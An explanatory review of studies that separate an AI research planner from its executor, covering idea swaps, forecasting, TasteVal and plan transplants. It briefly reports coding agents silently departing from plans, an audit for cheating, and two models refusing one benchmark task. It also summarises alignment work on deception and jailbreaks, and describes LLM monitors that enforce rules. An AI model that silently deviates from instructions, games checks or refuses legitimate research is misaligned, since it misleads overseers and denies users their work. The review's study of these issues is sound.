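Crashes may not be the only reason the planner's ideas narrowed. Si and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning also narrows the range of a model's answers in mathematics and coding. They also trained on a single prompt for each task, which may have made the narrowing worse. They tried rewarding longer outputs, penalising ideas that resembled earlier ones, and showing the planner past results, but saw no clear gains. Repeating the training with an executor that rarely crashes would show how much of the narrowing comes from the executor.

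### A swap in both directions

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the open-weight Kimi K3, write ideas for three tasks. Each model then implemented its own ideas and the other's, in a small crossed design with two planners and two executors.

The study's tasks come from MLE-bench, a collection of past machine-learning competitions with tasks such as predicting taxi fares or classifying toxic comments. The planner starts from a working solution of middling quality and proposes changes to it. It is told to limit each idea to "ONE atomic change" and to describe it precisely enough that another engineer could implement it from the text alone. The executor, a coding agent, must implement only that idea, and the evaluator stops any run after 15 minutes.

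Competitions use different scoring scales, so Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by the standard deviation (σ) of all the changes on the same task. For 58 of the 66 ideas in the swap, the two executors' scores were within 0.25σ of each other, and for 25 they were identical. Neither model appears to have had much advantage in implementing its own ideas.

The exceptions were of two kinds. Some ideas were open-ended, for example about which additional data to use, so the two models ran different experiments from the same description. In other cases, one implementation failed, for example because a model set its own time limit, stopped before training had finished and submitted a trivial prediction. Ideas that named exact settings gave the same result with either executor. This fits the earlier point about filtering web pages, where a vague plan leaves part of the choice of direction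 to the executor.

The figure of 58 out of 66 probably understates how much the executor matters. Most ideas in the study's main dataset changed the score very little, and two implementations of an idea that does almost nothing will agree even if one is careless. A few changes were larger than 3σ, and these outliers increase σ, which makes the 0.25σ margin more generous. Bansal and colleagues also excluded failed runs from their main analysis. If they did the same in the swap, the 66 ideas omit the cases where the choice of executor mattered most.

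In the main dataset, where each model implemented its own ideas, Fable 5.1's ideas raised the score 88% of the time when the instructions asked for an improvement, compared with 52% for Kimi K3's. That gap could come from choice of direction or implementation skill. In the swap, however, which of the two models implemented an idea rarely changed the score, so the gap probably reflects choice of direction. Failed runs count against a model here, but no more than 19 of the 288 runs failed, so they are unlikely to explain most of a gap this large. The main limitation is that the swap covered three tasks, while the main dataset covered eight.

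### Forecasting a result from its description

The main purpose of the study was to test whether models can predict how much an idea will change the score. This also gives evidence about the role of the executor. Let *d* be the written description of an idea and *y* the change in score after somebody implements it. The variance of *y* has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[y \mid d]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid d)]$$

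Part of the variance in results comes from differences between descriptions. The rest comes from differences between implementations of the same description and from random variation between training runs. A forecaster who sees only the description can predict at most the first part. So if such forecasts explain 40% of the variance, implementation and random variation together account for at most 60%.

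Bansal and colleagues asked five models for forecasts and measured *R²*, the share of the variance in outcomes that a straight-line fit to the forecasts explains. Claude Opus 5.5 did best at 0.49, followed by Fable 5.1 at 0.41 and GPT-6 Astra at 0.38. The open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 0.18 and 0.13. The models were better at predicting whether a change would help or hurt. Opus 5.5 was right 82% of the time and Kimi K3 69%. All five underestimated the large changes.

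These forecasts used the executor's code as well as the description. Without the code, *R²* fell for the three strongest models, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. The description therefore seems to contain most of what the models could use. One weakness of the bound is that each model implemented its own ideas in this dataset, so a forecaster might recognise a strong model's writing and expect competent code. Some of the executor's skill would then count as a property of the description.

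The description of an idea can determine its outcome even when that outcome is hard to predict, so a low *R²* does not show that the executor matters. For example, GPT-6 Astra was asked for a change that would make a dog-breed classifier worse, and it proposed a tenfold increase in a penalty that keeps the classifier's weights small. The change was a single number, so the executor had almost nothing to decide. Opus 5.5 forecast that the score would worsen by 1.29σ, but it improved by 1.00σ.

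The swap and the forecasts suggest that on small, precisely described changes, the idea largely determines the result, and that models often can't predict that result. Kimi K3 shows the separation most clearly, since it usually matched Fable 5.1's scores when implementing an idea but was much worse at forecasting and at proposing improvements. Forecast accuracy also depended heavily on the task. For example, Opus 5.5's *R²* was 0.94 for toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of the unexplained variance is random variation that no forecaster could predict.

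### Why the two studies disagree

In the first study, changing the executor halved the number of working GRPO ideas. In the second, it rarely made a difference. The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Si and colleagues | Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Executors compared | Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 |
| How the executor works | Writes patches without running them | Coding agent |
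| Task | Changing the training of language models | Changing solutions to small competition tasks |
| Size of an idea | No limit | One change |
| Measure | Completion rate | Difference in score |

The choice of measure may explain much of the disagreement. An executor can fail on half of the ideas and still get the right score for the rest, so the two findings are compatible. Comparing scores on the ideas that both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 completed would test this.

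Newer models are probably better executors, but that can't be the whole explanation. The same two models were 42 percentage points apart on GRPO and only 12 points apart on nanoGPT, so the task also matters. The one-shot patching system probably contributed too. GPT-5 might have successfully implemented many of the failed ideas if it could have read the error messages from its runs, and Si and colleagues recommend a more capable coding agent with access to tools.

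Si and colleagues published their tasks and the records of their runs, so another team could give the same ideas to a current coding agent. If the agent completed nearly all of them, the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 would mostly reflect when the test was run and the patching system it used. Until then, the result of the swap holds only for small, well-specified changes. Larger research projects leave many more decisions to the executor, and a model that can apply one change to a working script may still be unable to build a new training method.

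### Human and AI ideas with the same agents

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the study that gave some agents human ideas to start from, compares human and AI ideas twice, but only one comparison uses the same executor for both kinds of ideas.

In the study's main comparison, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed and coded their own methods for training faults such as deception out of small models, while the research team implemented the 30 human ideas. Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work, reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is for the agents' best method, averaged over several runs with more than 100 attempts each. The 20% is the average for proposals from six people who had one attempt each. Anthropic also says the agents' best method performed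 20% better than the best human proposal. If that is a relative difference, the best human idea closed about 70% of the gap.

The scores also depend heavily on implementation details. A method scores zero if it fails to improve any one of the benchmarks, or if it clearly damages the model's general abilities. On three of the seven faults for which people proposed ideas, no human idea scored above zero. A good idea with a badly chosen learning rate would score zero, just like a worthless one. The agents, unlike the people, could try again with another learning rate. This comparison is therefore weak evidence about who chose better directions.

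The fairer comparison used the same Opus 4.8 agents in every run. On the same seven faults, 30 runs that started from a human idea improved at about the same rate as 30 runs without one and reached similar scores.

A further experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests, suggests why. The team compared groups of five agents that started with no human idea, one shared idea or five different ideas, and ran each arrangement seven times. The groups without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error. Groups that started with five ideas tried a wider range of methods at first, but this variety disappeared within about 20 attempts, and all the groups ended up using mostly one family of methods.

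These runs used the same executor, but the human ideas determined only the start of a search in which the agents made every later choice. The starting points may also have been more alike than they seem. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method share the core technique of training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives to a plain question.

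## TasteVal: models and human experts direct the same coding agent

In the jailbreak experiment, people influenced only the start of a search that AI agents then controlled. In TasteVal, a benchmark that Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research published in October 2026, one planner stays in charge from the first experiment to the last. The planner, called the Researcher, can be a person or a model. The executor, called the Coder, is the same in every run.

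### The rules between Researcher and Coder

The Researcher describes experiments in plain language. It can search the web, read the task files and keep notes, but the system blocks Python and other commands that could run an experiment. It sees the training data and a validation set, which it uses to check its progress. It can't see the Coder's code or the test set, which determines the final score.

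The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code at the same reasoning setting. Nobody tells it whether a description came from a person or a model. It must not change anything the Researcher specified, such as the size of a model or the amount of data. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder marks the experiment as failed and reports what was missing. It may not run extra variants, and it must report only what happened, without explaining the results or suggesting next steps.

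These rules are necessary because Opus 4.8 is itself a good planner. If the Coder could fill gaps, a weak Researcher could write "make the model better" and get credit for the Coder's ideas.

Two monitors, also Opus 4.8, enforce the rules. The experiment monitor reads each description before the Coder does. It rejects descriptions that contain code or low-level details, specify file locations, leave research decisions to the Coder, or would reveal test data. A rejection uses no GPU time, and the Researcher can read the reason and try again. The monitor's decisions matched Jaffe and Sherburn's own on all 30 descriptions they checked, though its error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

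The report monitor checks the Coder's report before the Researcher reads it, and sends it back if it contains test scores, interpretations or research advice. The monitor reads only the main text file, so it would miss advice written inside a plot or an attachment.

Neither monitor compares the Coder's code with the description. If the Coder departed from a plan without mentioning it, as coding agents sometimes do, the Researcher would draw conclusions from an experiment the Coder never ran. After each run, an automated auditor with access to the logs looked for submissions that broke the task's rules, and Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed its findings by hand. The audit catches cheating but does not directly test whether the Coder followed the plan.

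Because an experiment can take hours, a fourth agent, the Liaison, answers the Researcher's questions about what the Coder is doing. All 24 human experts asked it questions, with a median of 28 per run. Models asked questions in 69% of their runs, with a median of 4 in those runs.

### One experiment from start to finish

Jaffe and Sherburn illustrate the exchange with a task they wrote but did not include in the benchmark. The Researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The Coder then trains a small language model on the selection, using a fixed script. The score is the model's average loss over the nine languages. Each language counts equally, although the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu.

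In the example, the Researcher first asks for a simple baseline with no filtering. Each language gets an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, and the Coder takes documents in order. When a language runs out of text, the Coder starts over, so the model sees the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher also specifies the random seed for shuffling, keeps the default training settings, and asks for the loss in each language and the number of repeated documents.

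The experiment monitor accepts this description because it specifies every research decision and leaves the code to the Coder. The Coder writes a program to select the documents, trains the model and sends the training curve to a page that the Researcher can watch live. The Coder then scores the finished model on the validation and test sets and writes a report. The server removes the test score, the report monitor checks the text, and the Researcher receives the nine validation losses.

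The Researcher now has to interpret those nine numbers. A high loss on Zulu could mean that repeating the same text doesn't help much, that the Zulu pages are low quality, or that Zulu needs a larger share of the budget. Each explanation calls for a different next experiment, and the Researcher has limited GPU hours to find the right one.

A vague request such as "filter out the bad pages" would probably fail the monitor's check, so the Researcher has to choose the quality measures, cut-offs and proportions. This clearly separates direction choice from implementation, but a Researcher also needs to write complete specifications to score well. Recent models do this easily. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, and the monitor rejected only one proposal for every two runs. GPT-3.5 proposed about 403 per run and the monitor rejected 233 of them, so its low score is partly due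 to its inability to follow the rules.

### Tasks, budgets and experts

TasteVal has eight tasks involving text or images. Topics include choosing training data, training language models from scratch, refining trained models, modelling human preferences, and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models can't learn the answers. They spent an average of 30 hours designing and building each task, and tried to break each one by hand and with AI agents before using it. They required the best possible score on each task to be far beyond what an expert would reach, so that the benchmark would still be useful for models better than the experts.

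Each run has a budget of 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 GPU and 120 hours of real time. The 40 hours count only the time when the GPU is busy, so a Researcher can think between experiments without using up its computing budget. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time, so it can learn from each result before choosing the next experiment. No human run reached the real-time limit, and only 1.3% of model runs did.

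The 24 human experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before they began. The experts directed the same Coder under the same budgets as the models, but were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

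This is a demanding baseline. Experts made three attempts per task on average, so a model that matches the baseline did as well as the best of about three experts. But with so few attempts, different experts might have set a much higher or lower standard. Jaffe and Sherburn's confidence intervals treat the baseline as fixed, so they leave out this uncertainty. Human attempts cost an average of $9,123 each, or about $219,000 for all 24, which probably explains why there weren't more.

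### The two measures

The *compute multiplier* measures how much computing a Researcher needs to reach a score, compared with the expert baseline. Two runs rarely end on the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores, *s\**:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s^*)}{C_{\text{model}}(s^*)}$$

Here *C(s\*)* is the number of GPU hours needed to reach that score. It is the whole 40-hour budget for the run that finished lower, and the time taken to first reach *s\** for the run that finished higher. Suppose an expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 hours, and a model passes 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes with 1.5. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2, so the model needed half as much computing as the expert to reach 1.0.

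The *performance multiplier* ignores computing time and compares the final scores. Jaffe and Sherburn rescale each score so that a deliberately weak submission gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1:

$$s = \frac{y - y_{\text{naive}}}{y_{\text{expert}} - y_{\text{naive}}}$$

In this formula, *y* is the submission's test score. The model in the example has a performance multiplier of 1.5. Each model made six attempts at each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn combined the results across tasks with a geometric mean, which keeps a single extreme multiplier from dominating.

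For the compute multiplier, Jaffe and Sherburn use GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0 as reference points in addition to the experts. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date and then convert the result into human units. If they compared every model directly with the experts, all models that score below the experts' first submission would get the same multiplier, and a model that beat the experts would get no credit for how far it surpassed them.

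The conversion uses models that can be compared with both references. If such a model has a multiplier of 0.8 against the experts and 0.4 against Opus 5.0, Opus 5.0 appears to be twice as efficient as the experts. A newer model with a multiplier of 1.2 against Opus 5.0 therefore gets 2.4 in human units. The conversion ratio varies up to ninefold between tasks, which adds uncertainty to the result for any single model. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated their analysis with every model compared directly to the experts, and the trend over time hardly changed.

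### Results

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. These are the results for some of them, each at a high reasoning setting where the model has one:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
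| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best human expert per task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. The evidence that Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.0 are better than the experts is much weaker. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude across tasks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn treated as missing data. Scoring every model on the other seven tasks gave nearly the same results.

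The 2.3 figure describes efficiency on these tasks. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) points out that it doesn't mean Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times better than a researcher at every kind of research.

All of these Researchers had the same Coder, so the results show that planners can differ greatly when the executor is strong. Fable 5.1 was nearly four times as efficient as Kimi K3, which agrees with Bansal and colleagues' finding that Fable 5.1 proposed better ideas.

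The compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and every 3.0 months after that (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change in trend.

### Why the two measures disagree

The most likely reason is that scores improve quickly at the start of a run and slowly near the end. Even among strong models, many runs stop improving before the budget runs out. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs and 43% of Fable 5.1's improved their test score after 30 GPU hours. A small lead in the final score can therefore correspond to many more GPU hours of computing.

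The table is consistent with this explanation. Between o1 and GPT-5.2, the performance multiplier rose 3.2-fold and the compute multiplier 4-fold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, performance rose only 1.6-fold while the compute multiplier rose 8-fold. The older models were on the steep part of the curve, where most improvements were easy to find, while the newer ones are close to the experts' final scores, where each further gain takes much more compute.

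The definition of the compute multiplier also makes it very sensitive to small differences in score near the expert's level. Suppose an expert's score jumps to 1.00 after 20 hours and stays there. If a model finishes with 0.99, the formula divides the expert's 20 hours by the model's 40 and gives 0.5. If another model reaches 1.00 after 20 hours and finishes with 1.01, the formula divides 40 by 20 and gives 2. The final scores differ by only 2%, but the multipliers differ by a factor of four. Averaging over many runs smooths these jumps, but the average will still rise quickly when models begin to pass the experts on one task after another. Models began to do so during the period in which Jaffe and Sherburn found the acceleration.

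They also recalculated both trends as if the runs had ended earlier. With smaller budgets, the compute multiplier doubled more slowly and the performance multiplier doubled faster, every 10.5 months for a 5-hour budget. This also fits the explanation, because shorter runs end before progress slows, which should bring the two measures closer together.

Both measures can therefore be right. The compute multiplier estimates how much computing time a better planner would save, and the performance multiplier estimates how much better the final result would be. For Opus 5.5, the improvement was about 14% larger than the best expert achieved. The performance multiplier showed no clear acceleration, but its trend may still have changed. The test for a change in trend found its strongest signal on the same date, in December 2025, though that signal could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.12).

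### Whether the split lowers the score

Separating the two roles could make a good planner look worse, because the Researcher can't read the code or look directly at what went wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having a single Opus 4.8 agent do both jobs under the same budgets. Its compute multiplier was 0.80 (interval 0.38 to 1.80), compared with 0.84 when Opus 4.8, as the Researcher, directed a separate Opus 4.8 Coder.

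This is reassuring, but the test could have missed a fairly large effect. The ratio between the two arrangements was 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so the split could have lowered efficiency by about 30% or raised it by about 65%. The arrangements also differed in ways that may have partly cancelled out. The single agent used the maximum reasoning setting for everything, while the separate Coder used a lower one. The single agent also ran about three times as many training runs, scored its work about half as often, and was slightly more likely to chase random changes in the validation score.

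No one ran this check on the experts, who may have lost more from the split than the models did. Human researchers usually look at code and data while they work. The experiment monitor rejected about 12% of the experts' proposals, compared with 2% of Opus 5.5's, and three-quarters of these rejections were for descriptions that left too much out. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last 10 GPU hours as they learned the rules. Jaffe and Sherburn note that rejections use no GPU time, so they don't treat them as clear evidence that the setup held the experts back. But rejections do take up experts' time and attention.

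### What a different Coder might change

The comparison of one agent with two used Opus 4.8 in every role, so it doesn't show how the result would change with a weaker or stronger Coder. TasteVal also uses a single executor, so it can't show whether a planner's effect depends on the executor.

Jaffe and Sherburn warn that changing the Coder, the tasks, the computing budget or the experts' skill could alter both a model's score and the doubling time. They also suggest that using a newer model as the Coder could substantially improve performance. In an appendix, they test how sensitive the results are to the choice of reference models, the date when the trend changes and the computing budget. The ranking was stable when they reduced the budget, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between results at 5 and 40 hours. But they report no run with a different Coder.

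A weaker Coder could change the ranking as well as the scores. Fable 5.1 usually put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts typically changed one thing at a time. A weak Coder would probably make more mistakes with Fable 5.1's larger requests, reducing Fable 5.1's lead over the experts. Similarly, among the ideas that Si and colleagues tested, complicated ones crashed most often with their simple executor. A stronger Coder might help ambitious planners even more.

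The Coder might also work better with some planners than with others. Three of the four models that scored above the experts come from Anthropic, which also made the Coder, and their descriptions may be easier for another Claude model to interpret correctly. However, GPT-6 Astra did nearly as well, and Bansal and colleagues found little sign that models were better at implementing their own ideas. Repeating the evaluation with a Coder from another company would test this.

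Without changing their design, Jaffe and Sherburn could usefully test a weaker model, such as GPT-5, working alone and compare its score with the 0.12 it got when it directed Opus 4.8. The difference would show how much GPT-5's own coding lowers its score. They made this comparison only for Opus 4.8, which was both planner and executor, so there was no difference in coding ability to measure. Outside teams can't run the experiment because the tasks are secret.

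### How experts and models chose experiments

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied between identical experiments, and they later ignored any improvement from a single experiment that was smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, and it rarely cancelled one partway through. Experts cancelled an average of 5.4 experiments per run, while Fable 5.1 cancelled 0.6, typically because of a bug.

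The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had a similar weakness, dropping good ideas after small tests. Fable 5.1 scored higher than the experts in TasteVal despite this habit. One likely reason is that Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have little scoring noise, which makes it less risky to trust a single result. The experts' caution would probably help more on problems where results vary a lot.

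Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the Researchers had new ideas. They used Claude Fable 5.0, with web access, to sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes. *Tuned* submissions followed a known recipe with adjusted settings, *composed* ones combined known methods in a new way, *modified* ones changed the structure of a known method, and *invented* ones contained a component that was not in the literature. None of the 540 was classed as invented, and a search through about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs found no inventions either.

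Most submissions from the weaker runs, those with a multiplier below 0.5, were tuned, while most from the better runs were composed. The human submissions were similar, with 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so the experts did not invent anything either. The tasks may be too short to reward invention, since a new method is risky with only 40 GPU hours to make it work. TasteVal therefore shows that models can choose well among combinations and adaptations of known methods, but provides little evidence about whether they can find new ones.

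More thinking between experiments seemed to help. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at a medium setting and 1.29 at its highest. In another version, the software did not let the model wait idly during an experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens. The model then often wrote down a numerical prediction and the conditions for stopping an experiment early. On the six tasks in this comparison, it was 1.38 times as efficient as at the highest normal setting, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no improvement. The Coder did not change, so these gains came from the planner. They suggest that some of what TasteVal measures as taste depends on how many tokens a laboratory is willing to pay for.

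### When the score is hidden

In TasteVal, the Researcher can reliably measure its progress at any time, which is rarely possible in real research. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher had no validation set and was told only that the Coder's work would receive a hidden score.

Hiding the score roughly halved both models' compute multipliers, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. In almost every run, the models built their own tests to replace the hidden score. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that it thought resembled the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that part often predicted the real score poorly.

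Both multipliers compare a model working without the score to experts who always had it. Experts would probably also do worse without it, so the multipliers probably understate how well the models would compare with experts under the same conditions. But choosing what to measure is an important part of research judgment, and the main version of TasteVal makes that choice for the Researcher.

### What the tasks leave out

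The Researcher also never chooses its problem. Every task comes with a goal, data and a scoring method, and TasteVal tests only how well the Researcher pursues that goal. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that this leaves out part of what they mean by research taste.

Some evidence suggests that models are weaker at judging which projects are worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research and discuss their disagreements. They estimate that human researchers agree with each other 77% of the time on the 92 pairs in the final benchmark. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the human preferences 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But in the Stanford trial, experts' ratings of untried proposals were a poor guide to the finished papers, so a model that disagrees with experts is not necessarily wrong.

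The tasks are also small and easy to check. Scoring typically takes less than 10 minutes, and all development fits on one GPU, while frontier laboratories run many large experiments in parallel. A planner that is good at learning from a series of quick results may be less good at designing fifty experiments that run at once and take a month.

However, the 2.3-fold advantage of Opus 5.5 could understate how much a laboratory would gain by using it, because TasteVal gives people and models the same GPU hours but not the same amount of money. An Opus 5.5 run cost an average of $282, including all the agents and the GPU, about one-thirtieth of the cost of an expert's run. With the same budget as an expert, the model could think for longer or make several attempts and keep the best one.

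Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of how AI could speed up its own development, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent trend will continue, that the unmeasured parts of taste will improve just as fast, and that progress on small tasks will carry over to frontier research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited TasteVal as one reason he now expects AI to be able to improve itself in 2027 instead of 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026).

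## Plans exchanged between a stronger and a weaker agent

TasteVal varied only the planner, while Chen and colleagues varied both the planner and the executor. They had found that one AI agent built much better predictive models than another, and they wanted to know whether the stronger agent was a better programmer or made better choices. In a procedure called a *plan transplant*, they had each agent's finished design written up in plain text, without code, and gave it to the other agent to implement from scratch.

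### The task and the score

The agents worked on *prognostics and health management*, a branch of engineering that uses sensor data to detect faults in machines and predict how long they will last. The benchmark has 24 public datasets on equipment such as bearings, batteries, jet engines, wind turbines and trucks. In one task, the agent gets vibration recordings and wear measurements from some milling cutters and must predict the wear of another cutter. Many datasets can be split in several ways like this, giving 58 test cases, or *folds*.

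The agent has two hours, including the time it spends thinking. It can use Python and the internet, and it must deliver a program that makes predictions for machines it has never seen. During the run it can check that the program works, but it learns nothing about the program's accuracy on the hidden machines. The main version of TasteVal supplied a validation set, but here the agent has to design its own test, for example by setting aside some of the machines it has data for.

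The score is the percentage of a baseline's error that the agent's program removes:

$$S = 100\,\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{E}{B}\right)$$

In this formula, *E* is the program's error and *B* is the baseline, the average error of two simple models not tuned to the task. If the baseline is off by 40 flights on average when predicting an engine's remaining life and the agent's program is off by 24, *S* is 40. A program scores zero if it doesn't run or does worse than the baseline. The team averages the scores within each dataset and then across the 24 datasets.

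Among four large models, GPT-6 Astra scored highest (43.0) and GPT-6 Luna lowest (30.8), with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash in between. The team chose Astra and Luna for the transplant because their scores were furthest apart. Astra is OpenAI's flagship, and Luna is its lower-tier model for routine work. Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Astra costs a hundred times as much, at $10 and $50, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

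When the team repeated the whole benchmark, no agent's average changed by more than 1.2 points, but two runs of the same agent on a single dataset could differ by more than 30 points. The averages are therefore much more reliable than the results on individual datasets.

### How a design moves between agents

After an agent finished a fold, a separate session of Astra read the delivered code and the commands from the run, but not the data. It then described the method in a plan of at most 900 Chinese characters, or about 500 English words. The plan left out code and any numbers fitted to the data, such as regression coefficients, but described every choice the agent had made, including settings it had picked by trial and error.

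Astra's plan for one of the milling-cutter folds was detailed enough for Luna to reproduce Astra's score exactly. Under the plan, the implementer uses only the three vibration signals, keeps the middle 60% of each recording and calculates the strength of the vibration in three ways. The implementer then raises each strength to a power and adds up the results over all the cuts so far. The power is 3 for two of the five models, 2.5 for two others and 2 for the last. All five are ridge regressions, which are linear regressions with a penalty on large coefficients, and the plan includes the weights for averaging them.

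The second agent got the plan along with the usual task and data. The team did not tell it whose plan it was, and told it to depart from the plan only where the plan conflicted with the task. Like the rules for the Coder in TasteVal, this instruction keeps the executor's own ideas out of the result, but it also prevented Astra from improving a weak design.

### The crossed results

| | Astra implements | Luna implements |
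|---|---|---|
| Astra's design | 44.2 | 36.8 |
| Luna's design | 31.5 | 31.0 |

Luna closed nearly half of its gap to Astra when it used Astra's plans. It gained an average of 12.2 points on the 18 datasets where Astra had done better, and lost an average of 13.3 points on the six where Astra had done worse. When Astra used Luna's plans, its score fell to within half a point of Luna's.

Chen and colleagues don't divide the credit between plan and executor, but we can do so by applying the Shapley value described earlier to their table. Astra working alone scores 13.2 points higher than Luna working alone. Starting from Luna alone, Astra's plan adds 5.8 points, and replacing Luna with Astra as the executor then adds 7.4. In the other order, changing the executor adds 0.5 points and changing the plan then adds 12.7. Averaging the two orders gives (5.8 + 12.7) / 2 = 9.25 points for the plan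 and (0.5 + 7.4) / 2 = 3.95 for the executor, so the plan accounts for about 70% of the gap.

The joint gain is 6.9 points, more than half of the gap. Astra's skill as an executor added almost nothing on Luna's designs but 7.4 points on its own designs. The invented example in the first section had the same pattern.

In a second run of each transplant, Luna scored 37.8 with Astra's plans, and Astra again scored 31.5 with Luna's. Averaging the two runs raises the plan's share slightly, to 72%. Differences between repeat runs of five conditions that used written plans imply a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for a single run's average. The joint gain of 6.9 points depends on four such averages, so its standard error is about 1.6, and the gain is far too large to be random variation between runs. The gain could still differ on another set of 24 datasets.

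The table includes no runs in which an agent followed its own written plan. The scores of 44.2 and 31.0 come from end-to-end runs, in which each agent designed and coded its own model. If working from a written plan lowers scores, it would therefore lower only those of the two transplants.

That loss is probably small, at least for Astra. In another experiment, Astra simplified its own plans by removing neural networks, merging groups of models into one and replacing unusual software packages. It scored 42.6 when it followed the simplified plans. If 42.6 replaces 44.2 in the table, the gap shrinks to 11.6 points and the plan's share is 73%. But these weren't the original plans, and nobody ran Luna on written versions of its own designs.

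### Identical predictions

Averages could hide large differences between what the two agents built, so the team also compared individual predictions on the 44 folds where the agents' scores were not both at the minimum or both at the maximum. When Astra worked from Luna's plan, its predictions were identical to Luna's on 16 of these folds and nearly identical on three more. Astra couldn't see Luna's run, and its programs shared only 1 to 3% of their lines with Luna's.

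This is possible because the plans are so exact. A ridge regression has a single solution once the inputs and the penalty are fixed, so any two correct programs will find the same coefficients. The matching results also show that Luna's code on those folds was almost certainly correct, since two programs written independently are unlikely to contain the same mistake. Luna lost to Astra there because of Luna's design. Bansal and colleagues saw something similar when Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 implemented the same ideas.

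Chen and colleagues say that an implementer *lands* a plan when it reaches the same result as the plan's author. Astra's two runs had the same outcome, landed or missed, on 56 of 58 folds, but Luna's two runs with Astra's plans agreed on only 47. The 11 plans that Luna landed in only one run seem to be near the limit of what it can implement.

### Plans written without the data

The transplant shows that Astra's designs were better, but Astra made them after experimenting on the data for up to two hours. To see how much it could have planned in advance, the team asked both agents to write plans without access to the data. Each agent saw the task description, the machine's documentation and a list of the files with their fields, sizes and sampling rates. Each agent then implemented both sets of plans on the real data.

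| | Astra implements | Luna implements |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's plan, written without data | 29.5 | 27.6 |
| Luna's plan, written without data | 28.0 | 26.0 |

Scores now differed by only about 1.5 points depending on which agent wrote the plan, for either executor. When the planners had worked on the data, the difference was 12.7 points for Astra and 5.8 for Luna. All four cells in this table come from written plans, so the comparison is cleaner than the previous one. The same Shapley calculation attributes 1.55 points to the plan and 1.95 to the executor, and the joint gain is close to zero.

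The small author effect is harder to measure than the large one. Luna scored 26.0 with its own plans in the first run but 23.8 in a second, which raises the advantage of Astra's plans to 3.8 points when Luna implements them. Astra's repeat runs gave an advantage of 1.4 points. The better model probably writes slightly better plans in advance, but the effect is not much larger than the noise, and the 44% share attributed to the plan is too uncertain to mean much.

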